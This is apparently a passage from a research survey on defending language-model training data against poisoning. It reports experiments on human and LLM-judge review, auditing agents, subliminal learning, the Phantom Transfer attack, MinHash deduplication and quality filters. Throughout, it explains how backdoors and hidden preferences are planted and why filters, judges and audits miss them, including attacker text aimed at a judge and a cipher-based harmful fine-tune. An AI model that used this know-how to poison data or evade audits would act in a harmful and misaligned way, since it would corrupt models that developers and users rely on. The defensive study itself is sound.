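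Reading a random sample takes much less work, and it can find poison in a small set that contains many poisoned examples. If 250 of 52,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five of them on average, with an 86% chance of at least three. If 90 of 100,000 are poisoned, which was enough to backdoor GPT-3.5, there is a 41% chance that a sample of that size contains none. If 250 documents in the web corpus are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains any of them is about one in a thousand.

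### What people notice

Sampling a poisoned example helps only if the reviewer recognizes it as poisoned. The engineers in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* had at least four years of Python experience, and the researchers had explained data poisoning to them without describing the triggers. About 5% of the examples were poisoned. The engineers found every poisoned example when the trigger was always the same piece of code. They found 89% when a set of grammar rules varied the code, but only 4% when the trigger was adapted to each program. Nearly everything they flagged in that last set was clean.

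In interviews afterwards, one engineer described noticing an exception-handling statement on its third appearance, then using the editor's search function to find the rest. Searching didn't work for the grammar triggers because the code varied, so another engineer had to reread the code. With the adapted triggers, the first engineer found no pattern and flagged messy code instead. Reviewers should therefore do better with a tool that searches the whole set, but they still need to see enough repetition to become suspicious. Two of the engineers expected the adapted triggers to be very hard to find at a lower poisoning rate.

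Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment with images in *META-SIFT*. They showed 48 professional labellers 1,000 small labelled pictures each, 10% of them poisoned. The labellers caught 92% of the poisoned pictures when the attack had only swapped the labels, but missed more than 86% when it had altered the pictures and left the labels correct. They also flagged about 9% of the clean pictures, so they did little better than chance against the attacks that altered pictures. In a fine-tuning set, a swapped label corresponds to a wrong answer, and an altered picture corresponds to a prompt that contains a subtle trigger but has an acceptable answer.

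Some evidence on ordinary text comes from model inputs rather than training data. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students tried to pick out the one text in five that contained a trigger. They were right 97% of the time when the trigger was a sentence that didn't fit its surroundings, but did worse than the 20% expected from guessing when the trigger was a topic. The task was easier than a real review because the students knew that exactly one of the five texts contained a trigger.

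Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often people spot poisoned examples in a set of chat prompts and responses. Reviewers would presumably notice gibberish or a recipe for a weapon. The results for topic triggers give little reason to expect that they would notice a refusal or a product recommendation that appears only with certain subjects.

### Setting up a language-model judge

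An LLM judge can read a whole fine-tuning set at a small fraction of the cost of human review, but its findings depend heavily on its instructions. Furukawa and Oprea had a judge rate the quality of each contribution to their mathematics set, but this was of little use because the poisoned contributions were well written.

Draganov and colleagues used a more elaborate, two-stage judge built on GPT-5.1-mini. In the first stage, the model reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples together, decides whether the set looks poisoned, and describes any suspicious theme. In the second, it answers yes or no to whether each example in the full set matches that description. To show how well a judge could do with perfect information, the researchers also built an "oracle" version, replacing the first stage with a full account of the attack, including its target, how they made the data, and what signs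 to look for.

Looking at many examples together lets the judge notice repetition, as the engineers did. But the first stage covers only a sample, which may include few of the poisoned examples. If 90 examples in a set of 100,000 were poisoned, the sample would contain about one of them. If the judge doesn't recognise a theme in the sample, it has nothing to look for in the second stage.

The team first tried these judges on known attacks:

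| Dataset | Did the judge know the attack? | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare word as trigger | No | 100% | 6.0% |
| Examples that give the model the persona of Hitler | Yes | 100% | 0.07% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless-looking replies that encode answers (two versions) | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Clean data | No | n/a | 7.8% |

The dish examples are the best argument for using a judge, because it caught all of them while a filter that compared word frequencies with those of the clean data caught none. The judge's perfect score on the encoded replies is weaker evidence. The judge had the code, and the clean examples were ordinary multiple-choice questions that didn't resemble the poisoned ones, so a simple rule might have done as well.

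A false positive rate of 6% is high for a detector that deletes what it flags. In a set of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, the judge would flag all 100 and about 590 clean ones, a precision of 14%. A person could check those 690 in about 12 hours and put the good ones back. According to Draganov and colleagues, the extra examples flagged in the rare-word set were undesirable even without the trigger, so deleting them might do no harm. But the judge also flagged 7.8% of a clean set, so a few hundred flagged examples are not evidence of an attack.

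### Judging the dataset as a whole

Some attacks use examples that are individually harmless and do damage only together. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore used Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent to judge whole fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the dataset line by line, request summaries of every part of it, query the models from before and after fine-tuning, run a safety benchmark and execute code. Its instructions didn't describe any particular attack. It gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

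They ran 20 audits on each of eight poisoned and five benign models. The table gives the share of poisoned-model audits that scored above thresholds set to allow different false-alarm rates on the benign models.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The two models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
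| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| The dataset and both models, with ten audits reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

With only 100 benign audits, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a single false alarm. If none is allowed, the score for the auditor with all tools falls from 56.2% to 6.2%. Some of the high scores for benign models were reasonable, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Pooling ten audits gave much steadier results than adding tools did.

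Reading the data helped the auditor mainly by showing what to test. One attack taught the model to answer harmful questions in a cipher. Ordinary questions did not reveal the attack, but the auditor learned the cipher from a few training examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb, and decoded the reply. In another dataset, only 1% of the examples were harmful. The auditor usually missed them when it read individual lines but found them once it had summaries of the whole dataset.

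An attacker can plant text in the data that is addressed to a language-model judge, a weakness that statistical tests don't have. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor this way and failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### Subliminal learning

The auditor did worst on a set of number sequences written by a misaligned model. When it did flag the set, it often did so because it misread the repeated request to "give only the numbers" as an attempt to get around the model's safety training. The attack with number sequences uses subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. In their experiments, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those lists came to prefer owls too.

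*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students in that work chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had filtered out any output that referred to the trait. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way. The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same parameters, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and the student picks up the preference as a result.

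A stronger judge may not help here, because the numbers may have no meaning for any reader to detect. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), models shown hundreds or thousands of these examples could not name the hidden trait. The researchers also found a trace of the trait in a model's gradients on the data, but they say they probably could not have interpreted it without already knowing the trait.

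Gisler and his co-authors tested whether the effect also occurs in meaningful prose. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. One LLM judge discarded every paraphrase that departed from the original meaning, and a second judge disagreed with about 2% of those the first accepted. Fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases still raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls.

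Next, the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. A judge reading the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases would most likely conclude that they were hostile to dolphins. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

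Several newer methods try to stop the trait from being learned without looking for it in the text of the examples. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing the prompts failed to stop the trait in many configurations, while a modified training procedure called liminal training suppressed it and kept much of the intended learning. According to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), filtering by influence scores doesn't reliably remove the responsible examples.

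Most preventive methods require the defender to know the trait already. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) makes this point and proposes a way to discover the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes another way, which is to search for a prompt that names the trait. On number lists from teacher models that each preferred one of four animals, the search succeeded whenever the data still changed the student's preference, even after the lists were diluted with unrelated numbers. A successful search gives the defender a name for the trait and a reason to reject the whole batch. The method has not yet been shown to work on ordinary prose with an unknown political or commercial slant.

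### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning has worked mostly between copies of the same model, and nobody would fine-tune an assistant on lists of numbers. Draganov and colleagues removed both limitations with an attack called Phantom Transfer, published in February 2026 and revised that October. A teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary Alpaca prompts as briefly as possible, and a filter removes answers that reveal the preference. The remaining answers are short and mostly correct, such as "Madrid" for the capital of Spain.

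The teachers were Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1. The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, so most teacher-student pairs combined different models. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. Across the 32 combinations of teacher, student and target, the students named the target in 51% of their answers to questions about favourites, such as a favourite religion or president. Students fine-tuned on clean answers named it in 0.25%.

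The team then applied five defences to the data from Gemma-3, fine-tuned the four students again and measured the attack. As a baseline, they removed a random 10% of the examples.

| Defence | Recall on the four poisoned sets | Mean attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | about 10% | 55.7% |
| Word-frequency filter | 4.1–5.1% | 51.6% |
| Word-frequency filter with the matching clean set for comparison | 4.3–5.4% | 52.8% |
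| LLM judge without knowledge of the attack | 0.1–1.2% | 53.3% |
| LLM judge with a full description of the attack | 1.4–5.8% | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing every example with another model | n/a | 35.9% |

The word-frequency filter flags examples with words that are much more common in the suspicious set than in a reference set. The researchers set its threshold to flag at most 5% of clean calibration data, so its recall of 4% to 5% is about what chance would give. It flagged many examples because of the formatting of computer code, which was not a sign of poison. The judge with no knowledge of the attack flagged a smaller share of the poisoned sets than of a clean one. It flagged requests for passwords and a credit card number, which were unrelated to the attack.

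With the full description, the judge found examples related to the target. In the Catholic set it flagged "choir" as a rhyme for "spire", and in the British set it flagged tea as an example of a liquid. But removing these examples hardly weakened the attack, so most of the effect must come from examples the judge did not flag.

Visibly slanted examples can also fail to transfer a preference. The team made another dataset by altering the teacher's internal activations, and the resulting answers were full of open praise for the target. In most settings, students trained on this data named the target or something closely related in fewer than 20% of their answers, a result the researchers call confusing. A judge that ranks examples by how slanted they look could therefore give its highest scores to the less dangerous dataset.

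Paraphrasing worked best, perhaps because it changes every example and doesn't depend on finding the bad ones. The very short answers may have made the test harder for paraphrasing, since there is no other way to say "Madrid". Longer answers would give the paraphrasing model more to change, but would also give the teacher more room to express its preference. In the dolphin experiment, paraphrases by GPT-4.1 nano carried the preference, so the defender has to trust the model that does the rewriting.

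Activation clustering, spectral signatures, isolation forests and SPECTRE, a more robust variant of spectral signatures, did no better. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the student, the attack success rate after filtering was still between 30% and 82%, depending on the method and target.

The last filter was a 4-billion-parameter model that the team trained on clean examples and on actual poisoned examples for the same four targets, which no real defender would have. The team used it to discard everything it didn't classify as clean. This stopped the Stalin attack completely but left success rates of 34% for Catholicism, 36% for the UK and 56% for Reagan. On examples it had not seen, the classifier chose the right one of five categories 40% of the time, twice the rate of guessing, so the individual answers contain some signal, but a weak one.

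The poison left one trace that the filters could not have used, a lower benchmark score after fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, after fine-tuning on Gemma's poisoned answers, but 56% after fine-tuning on Gemma's clean ones. A developer who saw only the lower score might blame the terse style. The full GPT-4.1 showed no consistent drop when the poisoned answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, so an attacker with a better teacher model might avoid this trace.

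### How far the attack reaches

These datasets were wholly poisoned, and the attack depends on the percentage of poison, so a contributor who controls 1% of a large dataset is much less dangerous than a supplier who writes all of it or a compromised model that generates it. Adding clean data weakens the attack, but the defender needs a large amount of it from a source they already trust.

The attack doesn't work for every target. In a further test, the team tried to make Gemma-3 models favour each of 30 public figures. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, mentions rose by at least ten percentage points for 11 of them, including Marie Curie and Neil Armstrong, and didn't rise at all for seven. The smaller models were less affected. The preference grew most easily for people the model was already positive about, although this tendency was weaker in the largest model.

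The experiments cover only short answers and supervised fine-tuning, mostly with a single run of each combination. The researchers thought the poisoned examples looked harmless but did not formally test human reviewers. They trained the open models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the original subliminal learning effect to LoRA. If the same explanation applies to Phantom Transfer, training all the parameters might prevent it, but nobody appears to have checked.

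### Questioning the trained model

Because the filters failed, Draganov and colleagues also audited the fine-tuned models. In the simplest audit, they asked each model four questions, such as what its favourite thing was and who it was loyal to. GPT-5 then read the answers and judged whether anything seemed wrong. It flagged models with a hidden preference for Reagan in 100% of evaluations and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 in 30%.

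GPT-5 was much less able to identify what was wrong. For any given poisoned model, it recognised a slanted preference in at most 60% of evaluations and mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. It did neither for the poisoned OLMo-2. A developer would learn that the model needed attention but not which dataset to suspect. The comparison with the control is also imperfect. Three of the four poisoned models were not Gemma-3, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves rather than the poisoning.

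The team also made a backdoored version in which talk of Reagan triggers a preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned, and the backdoor survived both the fully informed judge and paraphrasing. Here direct questioning was much less reliable:

| Model | Something is off: plain version | Something is off: triggered version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
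| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Even for Gemma-3, GPT-5 never identified a backdoor or mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The questions didn't contain the trigger, so the models' answers were unlikely to show the preference.

Two other audits did no better overall. In one, which was possible only with the two open models, the auditor wrote the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. GPT-5 found something suspicious in 60% and 100% of evaluations of the plain version, compared with 40% for the control, but in only 50% and 10% of evaluations of the triggered version.

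The other audit used Petri, an automated tool in which one model interviews another and rates its behaviour from 0 to 10. With the standard instructions, the scores for how much attention a model needed ranged from 6.2 to 7.8 for both versions of the attack, while the control scored 6.4. Instructions to look for favouritism or conditional behaviour didn't reliably distinguish the poisoned models from the control either. When Petri looked specifically for backdoors, the unpoisoned model scored 4.8, a higher score than two of the four backdoored models received.

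## Deduplicating a web corpus

A web corpus is too large for anyone to read in full, but developers already check every document in it for duplicates. They remove copies because repeated text wastes computation and makes a model more likely to reproduce it verbatim. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often.

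Deduplication as a defence against poisoning relies on the attacker repeating the same text. This is plausible, since copying one document is the easiest way to produce 250. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the poisoning objective. If the attacker does repeat the text, deduplication should leave at most a few copies, however many the attacker planted.

### Exact, near-duplicate and semantic deduplication

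Exact deduplication computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each document's text and keeps one document per hash. Changing a single character changes the hash. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed 67% of their filtered web documents through exact deduplication.

Near-duplicate deduplication finds documents that share most of their wording, such as the same article with two different footers. It removed 23% of the remaining documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a process that accepts some false positives to miss fewer copies. This step removed 52.6% of the tokens in Reflection's main web data.

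Semantic deduplication compares the meaning of documents. It treats two documents as duplicates if a model's representations of them, called embeddings, are similar, even if they share no phrases.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

MinHash, the usual method for finding near-copies, first breaks each document into overlapping sequences of words, often five words long. "The ferry to the island leaves at nine" contains four such sequences, and so does the same sentence ending in "ten". The two sentences share three of their five distinct sequences, so their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct ones, is 0.6.

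A hash function then gives each sequence an effectively random number, and the method keeps the smallest number for each document. Each of the five sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two sentences get the same minimum only if that number belongs to a shared sequence, which happens with probability 0.6. The minimums from many hash functions form a document's signature, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the documents' similarity. According to *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), the standard error with 64 hash functions is about 0.06 when the true similarity is 0.5.

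Comparing every pair of signatures would take far too long. The 12.8 billion documents left after exact deduplication for Olmo 3 form about 80 billion billion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by cutting each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, called rows, and looking only at pairs that agree on every number in at least one band. Two documents with similarity *s* agree on a given band with probability *s*^*r*, and they fail to agree on any band with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The probability of catching the pair is therefore

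1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20 rows. Two documents with a similarity *s* of 0.8 match in a given band with probability *s*^20, or about 0.0115, and have a 99.5% chance of matching in at least one band. At a similarity of 0.6, *s*^20 is 0.000037 and the chance of at least one match is 1.6%.

Some later descriptions swap the two numbers, probably because Lee and colleagues use *b* for the 20 hashes in a band and *r* for the 450 bands, the reverse of the usual notation. With 20 bands of 450 hashes, even two documents with a similarity of 0.99 would match only about 20% of the time.

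The table compares these settings with those for Olmo 3 and for FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

| Similarity of the pair | Lee and colleagues (450 bands of 20) | Olmo 3 (26 bands of 11) | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 41% | 56% |
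| 0.8 | 99.5% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

FineWeb treated two documents as duplicates if they matched in at least one band. The other two pipelines calculate the actual similarity of each candidate pair and reject matches below 0.8, so a loose setting adds computation but doesn't remove clean text.

The formula applies only to documents that the software compares with each other. To save memory and time, Ettinger and colleagues split their corpus into 32 parts, called shards, and ran MinHash within each one. If documents are assigned to shards at random, 250 near-copies of a poisoned page would be spread across all 32 shards, and about 32 copies would survive, one per shard. *DataComp-LM* (2024) measured the effect on a web corpus of 2 billion documents deduplicated in 16 shards. A single pass over the whole corpus would have removed another 45% of the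 documents.

### One text on many pages

Deduplication works best against an attacker who publishes the same text as a separate page on many sites. It could greatly weaken the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted by repeating 40 short texts. One of their experiments used 260,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 5,000 copies at about 50 tokens per text. If each copy were a separate document, exact deduplication would leave one copy of each of the 40 texts.

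An attacker can avoid this by pasting the text into pages with different content, for instance as a comment. If the attacker adds the same 40-word comment to the end of two unrelated 1,000-word pages, the pages share the comment's 36 five-word sequences, out of 2,036 distinct sequences in total. Their similarity rises from 0 to 36/2,036, or about 0.018, which is too low for any of the settings in the table to match them in practice.

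The page with the comment would also have a similarity of about 0.96 to a crawl made before the comment was added, so the software would normally keep only one of the two. Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recent version, which includes the comment.

Adding document-level deduplication to the simulated pipeline of Graf and colleagues did not change how much of the comment poison survived. Their pages came from a single crawl and probably included few older versions of the same page. Even with more older versions, a rule that keeps the newest one would not have removed the poison.

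A defender can instead look for repeated passages inside documents. Lee and colleagues join all the documents into one long text and sort every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. Identical passages then sit next to each other in the sorted list, called a suffix array, so software can find them in one pass. In C4, an older web corpus, they found a 61-word passage that occurred 61,036 times, even though its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs.

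Passage removal deletes only repeated text of at least a minimum length, which is 50 tokens for Lee and colleagues and 500 bytes, or about 80 words, for Olmo 3. The simulated comments of Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, which is right at the first limit and less than half of the second. A lower limit may be practical, because Lee and colleagues found no false positives when they checked 25-token matches by hand. They doubled that length to leave a wide margin.

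How much clean text developers lose depends on how aggressively they deduplicate. Removing repeated 50-token passages would remove 7% of the tokens in C4, and the Olmo 3 step removed 14% of the text by bytes. When Penedo and colleagues removed every repeated line across their snapshots of the web, they lost 77.8% of the tokens, and model quality was no better than with their simpler method. Repeated text includes quotations and licences, and Lee and colleagues warn that removing it can strip a passage of its attribution.

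Moderate passage removal may still be worth doing to improve model performance. In small tests reported in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), models trained on data deduplicated with MinHash alone did worse than models trained after removing exact duplicate passages.

If investigators already have a copy of the poisoned text, they can measure containment, the share of its word sequences that appear on a page. A comment pasted word for word has a containment of 100%, however long the page is. The Beam pipeline uses this measure to keep test questions out of the training data, dropping any document that contains at least 30% of a question's distinct 13-token sequences. The same search would find verbatim copies of a poisoned comment, but only if investigators already knew its text.

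### A template with varied wording

Much of the near-duplicate text that Lee and colleagues found was machine-generated, with only place names, product names or dates changed from page to page. Exact matching misses such pages, but MinHash catches them when the changes are few and the pages are long enough.

Rewording lowers Jaccard similarity quickly, because each changed word can alter up to five of the five-word sequences being compared. Lee and colleagues print two versions of a spam message apologising for a delayed review. Turning one into the other takes 11 word changes in a text of 56 words, so by that measure they are 80% alike. But they share only 31 of their 72 distinct five-word sequences, a Jaccard similarity of 0.43. Under the Olmo 3 settings, such a pair would become a candidate about 0.2% of the time, and the check on actual similarity would then reject it. Their longest shared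 passage is 21 words, which is too short for either passage limit.

Lee and colleagues list this pair among the near-duplicates their method found. Their formula gives a pair with that similarity only about a 1 in 46,000 chance of matching, so the example is weak evidence that the method would catch other reworded templates.

Lowering the similarity threshold would catch more of them, but it would also merge legitimate pages built from templates, such as sports results and product listings. Those pages look alike but contain different facts, so merging them would remove some facts about obscure matches or spare parts that a developer might want a model to learn.

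### Documents that share only a claim

If 250 pages state in different words that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, they share a few short phrases at most, so their Jaccard similarity is close to zero. *INFUSER* (2026), which used a strict MinHash check to look for overlap between two datasets, describes the check as deliberately insensitive to paraphrases, summaries and restated facts. Such a check would also miss backdoor documents that share only a trigger, especially if the rest of each one is different random gibberish.

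Deduplication increases the share of the corpus made up of poisoned documents that have no near-copies. The Olmo 3 deduplication steps removed three quarters of the filtered web documents. If 250 poisoned documents with no near-copies had been among them before deduplication, all 250 would survive and their share would rise fourfold. This increase matters little for a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned documents, but more for an attack objective that depends on their percentage.

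Unique text can also be worse than duplicated text. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all 96 of their web snapshots together, they removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. A model trained on the text they kept from a 2013 snapshot did worse than one trained on the text they removed from it, which they had deduplicated separately. The kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

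Semantic deduplication could group pages that make the same claim in different words, but it would probably also group pages that get a fact right with pages that get it wrong, because an embedding mostly reflects a page's subject and style. If a group contains 90 honest pages and 10 poisoned ones, and the software keeps one at random, that page has a 10% chance of being poisoned. On average, the number of poisoned pages falls a hundredfold, but their share stays the same, and the corpus loses nearly all its honest writing on the subject.

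The Beam pipeline uses embeddings more cautiously. Reflection compared embeddings in its competitive-programming data to flag possible paraphrases of test questions, then used a language model to help review the matches. For the whole corpus, it relied on hashes, MinHash and a count of token changes. A developer worried about poisoning could review unusual groups in the same way, but a web corpus would have many more of them.

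### Repeating the documents that remain

After removing copies, some developers put copies of selected documents back. Ettinger and colleagues sort their web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers. A curve for each topic sets how often each tier appears in training. Their published example drops the bottom 40% of the text and includes the top 5% seven times. The Beam pipeline keeps the best 45% of its English web text and repeats it about 1.5 times on average and twice at most.

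Poisoned documents in those tiers are treated the same way. Suppose 100 poisoned documents survive every filter before this step. If their quality scores are spread like those of other pages, the Beam schedule would drop 55 of them, and the model would train on the other 45 about 68 times in total. If all 100 are in the top tier, the model would train on them about 200 times in total under the Beam schedule and 700 times under the Olmo 3 example curve.

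Other pipelines repeat documents that had many copies, or keep some of the near-duplicates. Widely copied pages tend to be better, so *FineWeb2* (2025) records how many near-copies each surviving document had and uses this count to decide how often to repeat it. An attacker who posts one page on many sites could therefore get it repeated in the training data, even though deduplication removed the copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, also gives more weight to documents with more copies but caps the weight for very large groups, which are usually spam or boilerplate. The cap would limit an attacker who posts a page hundreds of thousands of times, but a few hundred copies might stay below it. *UltraData-Code* (2026) keeps half of the files in each group of near-duplicates, so 125 of 250 near-identical poisoned files of the same type would remain.

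A lower cap on repetition would reduce this risk but would also lower model quality somewhat. On its English web text, Reflection found that its schedule got about 10% more out of the same computation than sampling the retained tiers evenly. Developers could also screen the most-repeated documents more thoroughly. A developer who can't afford to run an LLM judge over the whole corpus might still be able to afford one for the top 5%, which appears seven times in training.

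## Quality classifiers and other content filters for web text

A document's quality score affects how many times a model trains on it and, together with simple rules about form, decides whether it enters the corpus. Some developers also remove text on dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. These filters catch poison only if it is badly written or falls under a subject the developer excludes. They can catch a page of gibberish or a weapon recipe, but not a fluent false claim about the length of a river.

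### Rules about form

Heuristic rules check things that software can count. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in four public pipelines. The widely used Gopher rules limit symbols and repetition and require most words in a document to contain a letter. The pipeline for C4, an older web corpus, keeps only lines that end in a full stop or similar mark and drops pages that contain blocked words. For code, the StarCoder2 pipeline drops files that look auto-generated, have very long lines or contain too few letters and digits.

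Rules like these remove menus, price lists and broken pages with very little computation. They would probably also remove a page of mostly random symbols, which is one form that poison for a gibberish backdoor can take. They do not check whether a sentence is true or a program works.

### What a quality classifier learns

Most quality classifiers for very large corpora use fastText. It gives every word, and usually every pair of neighbouring words, a short list of numbers, averages these lists over the document and turns the average into a probability for each class. *FLUX* (2026) describes one with 100 numbers per word or pair, trained in five passes over 200,000 labelled documents. With only two classes, high and low quality, the calculation reduces to one weight per word or pair. If *m* is the average weight in a document, then

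score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*)).

Such a model captures almost none of a sentence's meaning. "The Yangtze is longer than the Nile" and "the Nile is longer than the Yangtze" contain the same words and share five of their six pairs of adjacent words, so the true sentence and the false one will get nearly the same score.

Averaging also hides a short passage inside a long page. For example, a 1,000-word page with an average weight of −1 scores 0.27. If a visitor adds a 40-word comment with an average weight of −4, which would score 0.02 alone, the page's average falls only to about −1.12 and its score to 0.25.

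The weights depend on which examples developers label as good and bad. For the classifier used to filter DCLM, the *DataComp-LM* project's web corpus, the good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The bad examples are random web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good examples are mostly questions with answers, and that few resemble text from an encyclopaedia or a book. Ettinger and colleagues used the same method for Olmo 3 and added two collections of chats.

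Nobody checked whether the random web pages were bad. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the DCLM examples and looked at documents that the classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality. Many of these, including news articles, were well-formed and informative. The classifier had apparently learned to give lower scores to text that wasn't in question-and-answer form.

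Other developers have a large language model grade a sample of pages and train a small model to reproduce the grades. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, uses grades from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its classifier has 110 million parameters and accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, so text further down a long page may not affect the score.

The small model also reproduces the large model's grades only roughly. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, trained a French and English classifier on 500,000 pages that Llama 3.1 70B had graded low, medium or high. In their test, the classifier gave a higher grade to 37% of the pages that Llama had graded low.

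### Comments on ordinary pages

Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would pass such filters if an attacker posted it in comment sections. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies a comment's chances of passing each step between the web page and the finished corpus. They replaced the real comments on archived pages with short poisoned questions and answers, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters for Olmo 3.

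| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the heuristic rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together removed 94.5% of the pages whose poisoned comments survived extraction, which would be their recall as a detector. But they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments, so they hardly distinguished poisoned pages from ordinary ones. Most pages were removed because of the content around the comment. The English filters, for example, removed six in ten of the pages that reached them.

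The wording of the comment made little difference either. In one test, a page passed the quality filter with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The team also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but their survival rate did not rise significantly. An attacker who can run the filters in advance therefore seems to gain little from polishing a comment, but could still learn which pages are likely to pass.

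An inclusion rate of 0.13% is small, but it is higher than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the Olmo 3 pool. At the 0.13% rate, an attacker who chose pages at random would have to comment on about 190,000 of them to get 250 into the corpus. Choosing only pages with comment sections would reduce the number to about 6,300.

Other features of the estimate make the attack look easier than it is. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account, and using only those pages would lower the inclusion rate to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would presumably delete many of the comments, but the researchers could not measure this because they posted nothing on real websites. They also tested only one pipeline, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

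Advertisements, by contrast, did not give attackers a usable way to insert text. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, and about 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a script would normally fill. About 6% did contain text in the page itself, but none of the text the researchers inspected came from an advertiser. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page.

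Text extraction can therefore be a stronger filter than any classifier, though only by accident. Graf and colleagues suggest using it deliberately, by removing comments or filtering them separately from the page. Separate scoring would prevent the averaging problem, but a well-written comment would still pass. Removing all comments would be more thorough but would also lose good text, since visitors also wrote the forum answers used as positive examples for the DCLM classifier.

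### Poison from protesters

Opponents of AI have begun to publish text intended to spoil training data. Website owners can forward requests from AI crawlers to a service called Poison Fountain, which generates new faulty text or code for each request. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported the service's launch in January and quoted its stated aim of damaging machine intelligence. The poisoning is thus meant to degrade models generally.

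In their study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. About 70% of the texts and two-thirds of the code samples contained invented facts, misused functions, broken logic or similar faults. The team then ran the texts and, for comparison, several kinds of ordinary text through reconstructions of three public pipelines.

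| Text | Passes DCLM | Passes FineWeb | Passes C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
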